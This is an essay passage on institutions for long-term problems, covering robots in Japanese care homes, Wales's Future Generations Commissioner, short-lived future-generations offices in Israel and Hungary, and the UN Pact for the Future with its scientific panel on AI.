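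AI might help most directly with ageing in care homes, which struggle to find staff. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes and found that those with robots employed more care workers on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. The anthropologist James Wright was less impressed after watching carers use robots in another Japanese home, because staff had to move, set up and supervise the machines. Both studies involved robots much less capable than those today's AI could make possible. Better machines might reduce the cost of care, but the savings would help public finances less if AI also reduced the tax revenue that pays for care.

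### Institutions for future generations

Some institutions can work on several long-term problems without choosing between them. In Wales, a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews their work. The commissioner can ask both how a council uses AI and whether it is ready for floods, but can't overrule its decisions. The commissioner opposed a motorway scheme costing more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government abandoned it in 2019, but the first minister gave cost and environmental damage as the reasons. State pensions are outside the commissioner's remit because the British government controls them.

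Public offices that represent future generations are easy to weaken. Israel set up a parliamentary commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary created an independent commissioner in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office four years later. Such offices are also less useful for AI than for pensions or climate change if AI's dangers arrive soon enough to affect today's voters.

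The Pact for the Future, which United Nations members adopted in September 2024, addresses both near and distant dangers. It includes commitments on climate change, a declaration on future generations and a Global Digital Compact, none of them legally binding. The digital compact led the General Assembly to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel resembles the one Chatonsky proposes, but has to publish a summary report only once a year. It doesn't take experts away from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the United Nations still has to fund both kinds of work. A few weeks after the Assembly created the panel, the secretary-general proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15 per cent.
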